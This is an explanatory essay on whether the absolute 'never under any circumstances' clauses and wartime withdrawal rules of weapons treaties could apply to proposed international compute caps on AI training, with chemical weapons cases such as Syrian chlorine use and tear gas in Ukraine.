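# Wartime clauses for an AI development treaty: whether "never under any circumstances" can bind general-purpose AI as it binds banned weapons

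## What does "never under any circumstances" add to a treaty when war comes?

States use arms-control and disarmament treaties to limit or give up certain weapons. Five of these treaties, covering biological weapons, chemical weapons, anti-personnel landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, open with a promise never to do the forbidden thing "under any circumstances" (the oldest has "in any circumstances"). This wording is an absolute clause, meaning that it makes a duty apply in war as in peace. An absolute clause is one kind of war clause, which is any treaty provision that keeps, suspends or narrows the parties' duties in war.

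Researchers have lately proposed a treaty on the development of artificial intelligence (AI), which is not in itself a weapon. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, lists proposals going back to 2023 and takes as its model a compute cap, a limit on the computation a developer may use to train an AI system. The systems at issue are mostly general-purpose AI, systems that can do many kinds of task, so the cap would affect both armies and civilians. Whether it would hold in wartime, and whether the words "never under any circumstances" would help it hold, depends first on what those words do in the treaties that already have them.

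### The wording

UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* describes the Geneva Protocol of 1925 as banning only the use of biological weapons, which left states free to develop and store them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned those activities too. Under its Article I, each party undertakes "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" the germs and toxins that the convention covers. Twenty years later, Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention applied nearly the same phrase to a longer list of activities. Its parties undertake "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, retain, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to make military preparations for using them.

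Article 1 of the 1997 landmine convention (the Ottawa convention, or Mine Ban Treaty) uses the same four words. Human Rights Watch (2025), a campaigning organisation that defends the convention, traces them to the chemical text and regards their meaning as established in international law. The words also appear in Article 1 of the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions and Article 1 of the United Nations' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017). The nuclear treaty applies them to testing, possessing or threatening to use a nuclear weapon, and to letting another state station one on a party's territory.

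Most of these verbs describe what states do in peacetime, in laboratories and depots. A compute cap would likewise govern preparation, but not how armies use the systems they already have.

The phrase covers only the acts listed after it. In the nuclear ban treaty, it does not appear in the later articles that require parties to keep up inspection agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency, report on disarmament and help victims. The phrase stops a party from granting itself exceptions, but drafters can still write exceptions or limits into the same text. A paragraph of the nuclear ban treaty's Article 4 begins "Notwithstanding Article 1 (a)" and lets a state join while it still owns nuclear weapons, provided that it takes them off operational status at once and destroys them by a deadline. The landmine convention lets parties keep a small number of mines for training, and the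 chemical and biological conventions ban a substance only when somebody holds it for a forbidden purpose.

### Four effects that people run together

People often treat four claims about these treaties as one: that the duty applies in war, that it binds a state whose enemy does not reciprocate, that a state cannot plead necessity to excuse a breach, and that a state at war cannot withdraw. The bar on withdrawal comes from a separate provision, which only some of the treaties have.

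War was traditionally a strong ground for release from a treaty because circumstances had changed, as Robert Kolb, a professor of international law at Geneva, recalls in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026). That doctrine does not apply to international humanitarian law, the body of rules on how armies may fight, because states conclude such treaties with armed conflict in view. Disarmament treaties are less clearly exempt, and Kolb classes the landmine convention as primarily a disarmament treaty and partly a humanitarian one, because it bans use. The phrase "any circumstances" largely settles whether a treaty applies in war, and Human Rights Watch reads it as covering every armed conflict, whoever started it and however grave it is. A limit on AI training would be less directly connected to combat than a ban on laying mines, so its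 drafters would have more reason to state that it applies in war, if that is what they meant.

A state that promises never to use a weapon "under any circumstances" accepts in advance that it may not use it even against an enemy that does. Under the Geneva Protocol, many states had kept a right to reply in kind through reservations (statements by which a state limits what it accepts on joining), so for them the ban covered little more than first use. The landmine convention allows no reservations, and its ban can bind only one side in a war. Russia never joined and has laid anti-personnel mines in Ukraine, which did join. Kolb thinks this imbalance led Ukraine to announce in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention, meaning that it would stop applying the treaty for a time without leaving it. The convention's parties held at a meeting that this was not permitted.

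Military necessity is the claim that a measure is required to defeat the enemy, and it has legal force only where a rule allows for it. Some rules of war do so explicitly. The Hague Regulations of 1907, for example, forbid the destruction of enemy property unless the necessities of war imperatively demand it. The five absolute clauses contain no such exception, so a commander has no legal argument for using mines even if he is right that nothing else will hold a line. A flat ban without the phrase "never under any circumstances" would have much the same effect, but the phrase guards against the argument that the ban has an implied exception for desperate cases.

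Yet a state can escape a duty that holds in war, against any enemy and whatever the need, by leaving the treaty. To prevent this, drafters have used a withdrawal freeze, which keeps a state that tries to leave during an armed conflict bound until the conflict ends. Under Article 20(3) of the landmine convention, a withdrawal normally takes effect six months after the depositary (the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's official records) receives notice. If the state is "engaged in an armed conflict" when the six months end, the withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict ends.

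The freeze applies if a state is in armed conflict on the last day of its notice period. A government that gives notice in January, while at peace, and is attacked in June remains bound if the fighting continues past that day. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all neighbours of Russia, withdrew in 2025 while they were outside any armed conflict, so their withdrawals could take effect. A freeze therefore gives a state that fears war a reason to withdraw early. The article also sets no minimum size for the conflict and does not distinguish attackers from states under attack, so on its face it would cover a state with troops in a minor war on another continent. The United States, a leading developer of AI, often has forces in combat abroad, and such a rule in an AI treaty could leave it with almost no way to withdraw.

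Article 20 of the cluster munitions convention has the same freeze on withdrawal, with six months' notice. *About the treaty to prohibit nuclear weapons*, a guide by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), describes the nuclear ban treaty as requiring twelve months' notice and barring withdrawal by a nation involved in an armed conflict. More exactly, the nation may give notice, but the treaty still binds it until it is no longer party to a conflict.

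The chemical convention has no such provision. Under Article XVI, a party may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the convention's subject have jeopardized its "supreme interests". It must give 90 days' notice to the other parties, the convention's Executive Council, the depositary and the UN Security Council, with a statement of the events. No other body can veto the decision. The biological convention's exit clause, Article XIII, is nearly the same, with three months' notice.

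| Treaty | Notice to leave | If the state is at war when the notice runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Three months | It leaves |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1992) | 90 days | It leaves |
| Landmine convention (1997) | Six months | It stays bound until the conflict ends |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | Six months | It stays bound until the conflict ends |
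| Nuclear ban treaty (2017) | Twelve months | It stays bound until it is no longer party to a conflict |

So a state could send notice under the chemical convention on the first day of an invasion and be free to produce nerve gas about three months later. But Article XVI preserves duties under other rules of international law, particularly the Geneva Protocol, so the older ban on use would still apply. The 90-day wait might outlast a short war but would hardly matter in a long one.

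The two exit rules have different origins. The freeze comes from humanitarian law, and Kolb notes that the landmine convention follows other humanitarian treaties on this point. The "extraordinary events" formula comes from arms control between rival powers, and Finke finds it in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and in the treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences. For AI, Finke recommends the arms-control model with four months' notice, based on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of such a facility so far took about four months, so members who gave notice at once could lift their own restrictions in time to stay ahead. Finke assumes that members cannot switch off each other's chips and that they comply mainly to protect their reputations.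 Under those assumptions, a government is more likely to join and less likely to cheat if it has an exit it can actually use.

A freeze would defeat that plan whenever a member was at war. If the outsider were the enemy, the member would have to let it build the data centre. Kolb raises the same worry about humanitarian treaties, that states may refuse to ratify because they fear being caught in an unequal war. However, a compute cap with a four-month exit gives an opponent only four months of assurance, at a time when it has little other assurance.

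### What applies when a treaty has no rule of its own

Where a treaty leaves these questions open, the general law of treaties applies. Most of it is in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), and customary law supplies the rest. Under Article 56, which Finke quotes, a state can withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. Kolb cites the maxim that whoever can do more can do less, so a right to withdraw includes a right to suspend on the same conditions. If a treaty freezes withdrawal during war, suspension would then also have to wait until the war ends.

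Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, if one party commits a material breach, others may in certain cases suspend or end the treaty. The text, which AALCO (the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization) reprints, defines a material breach as a repudiation that the Convention does not allow, or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. If the treaty is one where a party's breach "radically changes the position of every party", any innocent party may suspend it. A compute cap looks like a treaty of that kind, since one state's secret training run would alter the calculation for all the others. But paragraph 5 does not let parties use a breach to suspend or end provisions that protect the human person in treaties "of a humanitarian character". Kolb thinks this would probably have stopped Ukraine from relying on a Russian breach of the landmine convention,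 even if Russia had been a party. An AI limit probably would not qualify for this exception, because its provisions would regulate chips and computation, even if its purpose were to prevent mass death. Drafters can settle the question by writing their own rule on breach into the treaty, which would take precedence over Article 60.

Article 61 lets a party suspend a treaty that it temporarily cannot perform. Kolb reads this as requiring material impossibility, so inconvenience or military disadvantage is not enough. A state that is able to keep a compute cap therefore cannot invoke Article 61, even if keeping the cap would harm it.

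A government at war would most naturally invoke Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, on fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the earlier circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the duties still to be performed. According to Kolb's Lieber Institute article, no international tribunal has found these conditions met since the Convention came into force. Finke suggests they might be met if a state outside an AI agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking those inside.

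An absolute clause makes it harder to plead a fundamental change of circumstances, because parties who write "any circumstances" have evidently thought of war. Human Rights Watch argues that it is enough that Ukraine could have foreseen some armed conflict, even if not this one. Kolb answers that the test is whether the parties actually foresaw the change, and that whoever relies on that foresight must prove it. He grants, though, that the sweeping words of Article 1 of the Ottawa Convention may exclude the plea for the use of mines. Human Rights Watch also argues that Article 62 of the Vienna Convention is not available on the ground of war at all, because Article 73 keeps questions arising from the outbreak of hostilities outside that convention. But customary law would then govern the question, and a state could look for a similar plea there. In either case the state could not act immediately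 and on its own. Kolb points to the notification procedure in Article 65 and to a customary duty to consult the other parties.

### The argument for keeping such words to weapons

"Never under any circumstances" arguably suits mines, cluster bombs and nerve agents better than it would suit AI. Those weapons are discrete objects that an inspector can recognise and an army can give up while fighting on with the rest of its arsenal. They also carry a stigma, which the preamble to the nuclear ban treaty puts in terms of the "principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". General-purpose AI is not discrete in this way, because the same model may serve a hospital, a bank and an army's supply staff. It also carries no comparable stigma, and governments compete to attract the firms that build it. Under an absolute limit, a state at war would have to forgo something useful to its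 whole economy. If its leaders thought that survival depended on the next model, they might well break the promise and weaken the treaty's other promises too.

Supporters of wartime AI limits can reply with Human Rights Watch's point about mines, that the duty matters most when the pressure to abandon it is greatest. Rivals at war have the strongest motive to race and the least reason to trust each other's restraint. Nuclear weapons are also hard to reconcile with the argument from discreteness and stigma, since they are as discrete and stigmatized as any weapon, yet no state that possesses them has joined the ban. A government's willingness to accept a ban may depend more on how badly it thinks it needs the technology than on how easily a treaty can define it.

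## What would a treaty limiting AI development require, and what do the drafts say about war?

So far, researchers rather than diplomats have written the draft treaties that would limit AI training. The most detailed comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose staff believe that a superintelligent AI built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI's governance team (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), contains fifteen draft articles with commentary. The agreement would last until people know how to build superintelligent AI safely, which could take decades. The team calls many of its numbers best guesses and concedes that governments do not yet have the will to adopt the agreement.

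### What the fullest draft would require

Article I commits each party not to "develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" artificial superintelligence, and to prevent everyone in its jurisdiction from doing so. Article II defines superintelligence as an AI whose superhuman abilities would be enough for it to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can know in advance which piece of work would produce such a system, so Article I also prohibits activities that "materially advance" toward it. Unauthorised training above the draft's limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence.

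A training run is the computation that sets or changes an AI model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The draft measures a run's size in floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of arithmetic steps. Article IV forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training, which is further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP. Runs above 10^22 FLOP need a report to the agreement's technical staff and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, while smaller runs need no permission.

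The top limit is low by current standards. Scher and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, and that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. No treaty could stop people from using the many models whose parameters are already public, but the lower ceiling on post-training would stop anyone from changing them much. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

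A fixed limit would also weaken over time. According to an estimate the team cites, better methods have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a training run at the limit would produce a model that would have needed 27 times as much computation at the start. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training and allows officials to lower the limits.

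Inspectors cannot see a training run from outside, so the draft controls chips. Article V covers any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, each party must place all such clusters in facilities declared to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's technical staff, and hand over a register of their locations, types and numbers. Private owners may keep their chips, but only at monitored sites.

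Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so small owners could hardly break the cap. By the team's figures, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could break it in under three hours. A government that already had such a centre and expelled the inspectors could therefore start its first forbidden run without a long build-up, although training a much larger model would take more time.

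The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council, which governs the agreement. The Council approves challenge inspections (visits to suspected sites at short notice), sets policy and the budget, and appoints the head of the Technical Body. Either member can veto the Technical Body's decisions. The Council can act only by consensus, but it can amend the whole agreement without a vote of the other parties.

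### How these rules would work in a war

None of the fifteen articles contains an absolute clause or a withdrawal freeze, and none settles whether the limits continue, pause or narrow when parties go to war. The closest wording is the promise in Article I not to develop superintelligence "by any means", but that phrase refers to a state's methods and does not address war. The training ban in Article IV binds governments as well as companies and has no general exception for armies. However, the Technical Body may authorise larger runs for uses it considers safe and may check sensitive military sites more lightly.

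A flat ban of unlimited duration gives some reason to think that the parties meant it to last through a war. A government that wanted to be free of it could argue that limits between rivals depend on inspection and cooperation, which the war has ended, and plead a fundamental change of circumstances. Article XII counts against that plea because it provides for parties to use force against one another, so they evidently foresaw some fighting. On Robert Kolb's stricter test, that might not be enough, because a limited strike on a data centre is a different event from a general war. Another sentence in Article I or IV, stating whether the ban applies in wartime, would settle the question.

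The agreement's Council could also still work during a war between two smaller parties, but in a war between the United States and China it could probably decide nothing. It could not order a challenge inspection. Nor could it keep the limits in step with technical progress, because the Technical Body's head may change them alone for only thirty days. Each country's inspectors could block the other's runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP by withholding their signatures, if either government still let enemy officials into its data centres.

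Article VII goes further by requiring owners to switch off their chips if the Technical Body decides that it can no longer be sure what a cluster is doing. Read literally, the rule would require a state at war whose inspectors had left to shut down the data centres that run its hospitals' software and its army's logistics, even if it had never broken the cap. Council members could protect themselves with their vetoes, so the burden would fall mainly on other states. Putting "never under any circumstances" in front of the whole agreement would make this rule absolute along with the training ban.

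The register of clusters is another risk in war, because an enemy in an ordinary war over territory could use it to target the computers on which a civilian economy depends. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in concentrating chips, since concentrated chips are easier to watch and disable, and a believable threat to disable them discourages cheating. They chose not to require clusters to be located away from cities, partly because they think that others could shut a data centre down without much collateral damage. They add that other agreements might prefer to treat AI data centres as military facilities.

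### Force as a means of enforcement

Article XII allows a party to take "Protective Actions" against any state or other actor, whether or not it has joined the agreement. The party must have credible evidence that the target is trying, or is about to try, to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement's main articles. These actions include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chip clusters and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, the party must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Any action must be necessary and proportionate, may not be used to take territory or change a regime, and must stop once the threat is gone. The attacking state publishes its reasons and its conditions for stopping. Other parties promise not to treat a measured action as a provocation or to retaliate.

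The Council reviews a strike afterwards, and nobody has to approve it beforehand. Because the Council works by consensus, it probably could not censure the United States or China without that country's vote.

Scher and colleagues argue that states would act this way with or without a treaty. They cite Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly built by the United States and Israel that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They think an open rule deters would-be violators better than a silent understanding and makes it possible to restrain the states that strike. MIRI's *Summary* presents the agreement as a way to avert war, because it gives frightened governments inspections and a dispute procedure to use before they turn to force.

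The article's legal basis is less secure than its wording suggests. It relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers have long disputed whether a state may use force before an attack. A training run is much further from an armed attack than a missile on its launcher is. Parties to the agreement would have consented to the rule in advance, but a state outside it would not.

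A strike on another state's data centre would ordinarily begin an armed conflict in the legal sense. Enforcing the agreement could therefore put its parties at war with each other, just when they most needed to know whether the training cap still applied. A party that others had wrongly accused and bombed would have to keep the cap and refrain from retaliating because of a promise it made before the bombing.

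If the draft copied the landmine convention's withdrawal freeze, one party could stop another from leaving the treaty by bombing its data centres. A state bombed during its notice period would be in an armed conflict on the last day of its notice, so the freeze would hold it in the treaty. Drafters who wanted a freeze would have to exclude conflicts that began with a Protective Action, and the two sides would surely disagree about which conflicts those were.

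Article XII makes one duty give way to military need. Parties must minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The ordinary law of war would still forbid disproportionate attacks, but the wording is odd in a treaty whose training limits have no comparable exception. A state under attack could fairly complain that the agreement makes more allowance for its attacker's military needs than for its own.

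### Leaving the agreement

Article XV borrows the "extraordinary events" formula of the chemical convention, but it requires 12 months' notice, about four times as long.

The conditions for leaving are much harsher than in the weapons treaties. During the 12 months, the departing state must help the others certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. It must move its covered chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to a Council-approved place outside its territory, or make them permanently inoperable. As a non-party, it can still face Protective Actions if there is credible evidence that it is working toward superintelligence.

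A state that left during a war would thus give up computers it could have used to fight. A withdrawal freeze would keep the state bound by the treaty but let it go on running its existing models. Under Article XV, a state that left would have no large AI clusters, so a rational government that meant to obey the treaty would stay in. Article XV may therefore hold a law-abiding state more firmly than a freeze would.

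The rule depends on a state continuing to obey the treaty after deciding to leave it. A government fighting for its survival is unlikely to ship its best chips abroad to comply with a treaty it is leaving. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recall that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions. They list stronger measures that they left out of the treaty text. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's clusters that would let either side shut them off permanently. All new chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Parties could also house their main clusters in third countries, which could confiscate them.

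Such devices would not depend on a belligerent's good faith, but they would make joining the treaty riskier. A country that let a rival hold a switch to its data centres would have to worry that the rival would use it on the first day of a war, even if no one had broken the cap.

### Easy exit and the willingness to join

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is shorter and has no role for force. Its upper limit is also 10^24 FLOP, and systems trained with more than 10^21 FLOP face regulation such as audits and risk assessments. Parties would prohibit the "civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above the upper limit. This is broader than MIRI's draft, which lets people keep using existing models, and it would apparently cover the dozens of models that had already passed 10^24 FLOP by 2025. A party that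 suspected a violation would report it to the Security Council, and parties would settle disputes by peaceful means.

The words "civilian or military" make it clear that the ban applies to armies, but not that it applies in war, since armies also exist in peacetime. The Existential Risk Observatory, which proposes a treaty that would let AI safety institutes order developers to pause, also wants its treaty to cover models for civilian and military use. Miotti's text has no war clause and makes withdrawal easy. A state may leave after giving six months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events behind its decision, and it keeps its hardware. The treaty would take effect 60 days after the second ratification, so two states could be bound while every other AI power stayed outside. A member at war with one of those outsiders would have an obvious reason to withdraw.

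Finke gives the fullest reasons for wanting an exit. He judges rules for ending or relaxing an AI agreement by several standards, and ranks how well a rule preserves sovereignty second, behind how accurately it reflects whether the danger has passed. He argues that governments will probably change their minds about AI faster than about other subjects, so they will want a plausible way out before they sign. This argument is weaker if governments believe AI is very dangerous. Fear of nuclear war led states to accept international inspections that they would otherwise have found too intrusive, and Finke thinks a strong belief in AI risk would likewise make them care less about sovereignty.

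The four months' notice he recommends is at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 international agreements that two other researchers studied, so most of those agreements make a departing state wait longer. He estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A state with a lead of that size could lose all of it to a rival outside the treaty during MIRI's 12-month notice period, but not during his four-month one.

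Yet he would drop the right to withdraw if no state outside the agreement had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. His example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships and which no party could end for roughly its first 14 years. He considers it relatively successful and contrasts it with treaties whose exit clauses caused trouble. In 2002 the United States used such a clause to leave its missile-defence treaty with Moscow, and many states still do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

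| | Cap on training | Notice to leave | What a leaving state must do | Provision for war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 12 months | Give up or disable its large chip clusters | None, but allows strikes on violators |
| Miotti | 10^24 FLOP | 6 months | State its reasons | None |
| Finke | An agreed compute cap | 4 months, or no exit if no outsider could catch up | Cite extraordinary events | None |

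Finke does not discuss what his advice would mean for states at war. If every state able to build frontier AI had joined and the treaty had no exit clause, the general law of treaties would usually keep them all in, even during a war. That would bind a state at war about as tightly as an absolute clause combined with a withdrawal freeze. If two members fought each other, neither would face an outsider who could overtake it, but each would suspect the other of training in secret. Either could suspend the treaty for a material breach only if it could show that a breach had happened, and the evidence would be hardest to collect during a war.

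He also recommends that the agreement end after five years unless the parties agree on conditions for relaxing it or extend it for two more years. If the parties were at war on the expiry date, the agreement would probably end, because enemies would have to agree to extend it. MIRI's draft avoids this weakness because its duration is unlimited.

The two proposals differ mostly because they make different assumptions about what would keep countries in the treaty. Finke relies on reputation, so he makes membership easy to bear. Scher and colleagues assume a coalition strong enough to leave countries worse off outside the treaty than inside it. Non-members could not buy AI chips or chip-making machines from members, and members might bomb data centres that non-members built. If the coalition had that power, it would have less need to make leaving easy.

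Neither assumption looks safe in a major war. A government in mortal danger cares less about its reputation, and a threat to bomb the data centres of a nuclear-armed power may not be believable. An easy exit at least lets a desperate state leave lawfully and with warning, which does less harm to the remaining promises than a secret breach. But some members, knowing how short the warning would be, will prepare accordingly in peacetime.

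### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China, whose participation matters most to all these drafts, have started to talk. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in late September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. A Chinese statement called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share, according to the Greek trade outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

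On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the United States and China had established their AI dialogue and were setting up the channel for prompt warnings (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He also expected them to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. These measures would not limit training runs or computing power.

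Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two countries to set up a system for reporting incidents to each other, not a comprehensive treaty. Chris McGuire, a former White House official at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the summit's modest results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. The consultant Paul Triolo said each government would first need rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents. He thought the channel could remain useful when tensions were high, but that its survival would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information.

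MIRI's suggested path toward its full agreement starts with steps of this kind, including secure lines between officials and advance notice of large training runs, and with a joint pledge of "No First Use" of AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. The pledge would govern conduct between enemies but leave each side free to reply in kind, as many states' reservations to the Geneva Protocol once did for poison gas.

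## How can an absolute ban cover chemicals and germs that also have ordinary uses?

The chemical and biological weapons conventions are also the best evidence that absolute clauses can fit more than single-purpose weapons. Both have such clauses, and both govern materials that are mostly dual-use, with civilian as well as military uses. Factories need poisonous chemicals to make plastics and medicines, and laboratories grow dangerous bacteria to test vaccines. If an absolute ban can cover chlorine and anthrax without closing waterworks and vaccine laboratories, supporters of a wartime limit on AI can fairly ask why one could not cover AI.

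The chemical and biological weapons treaties ban a substance or object only when somebody holds it for a forbidden purpose. Specialists call this test the general purpose criterion.

### How the test works

Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids "chemical weapons", so the scope of the ban depends on how Article II defines that term. Article II starts with the broad category of toxic chemicals, meaning any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. That category includes thousands of industrial products, as well as compounds that nobody has made yet. The convention's three lists of chemicals, called schedules, serve only to direct inspections, so a chemical that appears on none of them can still be a weapon.

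Article II(1)(a) of the Chemical Weapons Convention treats every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless it meets two conditions. The holder must intend it for a purpose that the convention allows, and the "types and quantities" must be consistent with that purpose. The allowed purposes, listed in Article II(9), are peaceful uses such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not rely on poisoning as a method of warfare; and law enforcement, including domestic riot control. An army may therefore burn a poisonous rocket fuel, because it uses the fuel for thrust rather than to poison anyone.

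The condition on types and quantities lets inspectors judge a stockpile without proving what the state intends. A state that says it keeps nerve agent to test gas masks can plausibly need a small amount. If inspectors find 100 tonnes, testing gas masks no longer explains the stock, and it is a chemical weapon even if no officer admits to a plan to use it.

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention applies the same idea by forbidding germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no justification for preventing disease, for protection or for other peaceful purposes. But the convention has no inspectors, and the test is weak without them. The Soviet Union joined and then ran a large secret weapons programme, partly inside institutes that claimed to do pharmaceutical work. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

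A purpose test is compatible with an absolute clause because the test determines what counts as a weapon, and the clause forbids that weapon without exception. A government at war cannot argue that the emergency has made its purpose lawful, because the list of allowed purposes is the same in war as in peace, and poisoning enemy soldiers is not on it.

### Chlorine

Water companies use chlorine to kill germs, and the chemical industry uses it in very large amounts, so it is on none of the Chemical Weapons Convention's three schedules. According to The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, chlorine counts as a chemical weapon when somebody releases it as a method of warfare, in an act of terrorism or in any other deliberate attempt to harm people or animals. On the wording of Article II, it becomes one earlier, when somebody fills a cylinder with it intending to use it that way.

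The war in Syria tested this rule. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and international teams removed and destroyed the stocks that it declared. Syria kept its chlorine, as the convention allows. A joint inquiry by the OPCW and the United Nations later held the Syrian government responsible for at least three helicopter attacks with chlorine in 2014 and 2015. OPCW investigators also blamed the Syrian air force for a chlorine attack on Saraqeb in February 2018 that affected 12 people, according to the BBC's *Syrian air force behind 2018 chlorine attack on Saraqeb, OPCW finds*. The government at the time denied using chlorine.

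In the most recent finding, OPCW (2026) investigators concluded that on 1 October 2016 a Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one yellow cylinder of chlorine at the town of Kafr Zeita, near a cave system and about 300 metres from a hospital. The gas injured 35 people whom the investigators identified by name and affected dozens more. The weapon was an industrial gas cylinder in a cradle of steel straps with three fins, a design that Syrian forces later adopted as their standard. The investigators also had information that the high command had left the decision to use chlorine to commanders in the field.

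The purpose test worked legally, because nobody had to show that chlorine itself was an illegitimate product. But it could not be used to remove the chlorine before the attack, and proof came slowly. The Kafr Zeita report appeared more than nine years after the attack. The investigators studied over 15,600 files and 53 witness statements, and Syria cooperated with them only after President Assad's government fell in December 2024. They found only "reasonable grounds" for their conclusion, since they have no power to rule that a state has broken the convention.

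### Tear gas in policing and in war

The same riot-control agent can be lawful or unlawful depending on how it is used. The convention defines these agents as chemicals not listed in its schedules that quickly cause irritation or disabling effects, which disappear soon after exposure ends. CS, the common tear gas, is one of them. Police may use it because the convention allows law enforcement as a purpose, but paragraph 5 of Article I forbids parties to use riot-control agents "as a method of warfare".

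The usual reason for banning a chemical as mild as tear gas in war is that soldiers in a cloud of gas cannot tell what it is and may reply with something worse. Tear gas can also make other weapons deadlier. Reuters reported in 2025 that Western intelligence services had found Russian troops in Ukraine using it to drive soldiers out of their trenches and into the line of fire.

Paragraph 5 does not contain the words "never under any circumstances". They would add little, since a ban on a method of warfare matters only in war. The difficulty is that the convention does not define "method of warfare". The United States has held since 1975 that its forces may use tear gas defensively to save lives, for example to control rioting prisoners of war.

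In Ukraine the argument has been about facts. Laboratories working for the OPCW (2024) found CS in a grenade and in soil from a Ukrainian trench. The OPCW (2025) confirmed CS in further samples in February 2025, and the OPCW (2025) reported it again in June, including faint traces on the wreck of a drone. None of these reports identified who was responsible. According to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*, the OPCW's task was to determine whether the grenades came from the front line, not who had brought them there.

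Ukraine then investigated one attack itself, with OPCW help, and published its findings in November 2026. The investigators relied partly on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel, which they say shows a drone dropping a tear-gas grenade on Ukrainian soldiers in September 2024 (Quell 2026, *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*). They traced grenades of this type from a Russian state arms factory to a military arsenal and on to units at the front, according to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*. Ukraine counts more than 14,000 such attacks since 2022 and says soldiers needed medical care after 3,000 of them. Nobody outside Ukraine has confirmed those totals.

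Russia denies the charge. Its envoy said the report rests on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). He also accused Ukraine of using riot-control agents and chloropicrin, a choking gas (TASS, *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*). Ukraine has told the OPCW that its forces do not use tear-gas grenades against the Russian army.

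Officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop and asked for the OPCW to identify those responsible, according to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia*. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain went further, accusing Russia of violating Article I and calling it the gravest threat to the convention.

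Neither Russia nor Ukraine claims that the needs of war entitle it to use tear gas. Each denies using it and accuses the other, which suggests that the ban on its use in war still has authority after nearly five years of fighting. But if Ukraine's figures are even roughly right, a state can accept the ban in public and break it thousands of times in the field, because any army can buy or make tear gas for its police.

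### Why a compute cap ignores purpose

An AI treaty could copy this method by allowing AI training only for permitted purposes. Nearly every developer would qualify, since companies train models to sell subscriptions, hospitals to read scans, and armies to plan fuel deliveries. The treaty would prohibit the work of a laboratory that said it wanted to build superintelligence, as some do, but not the same work by a laboratory that called the result a better assistant.

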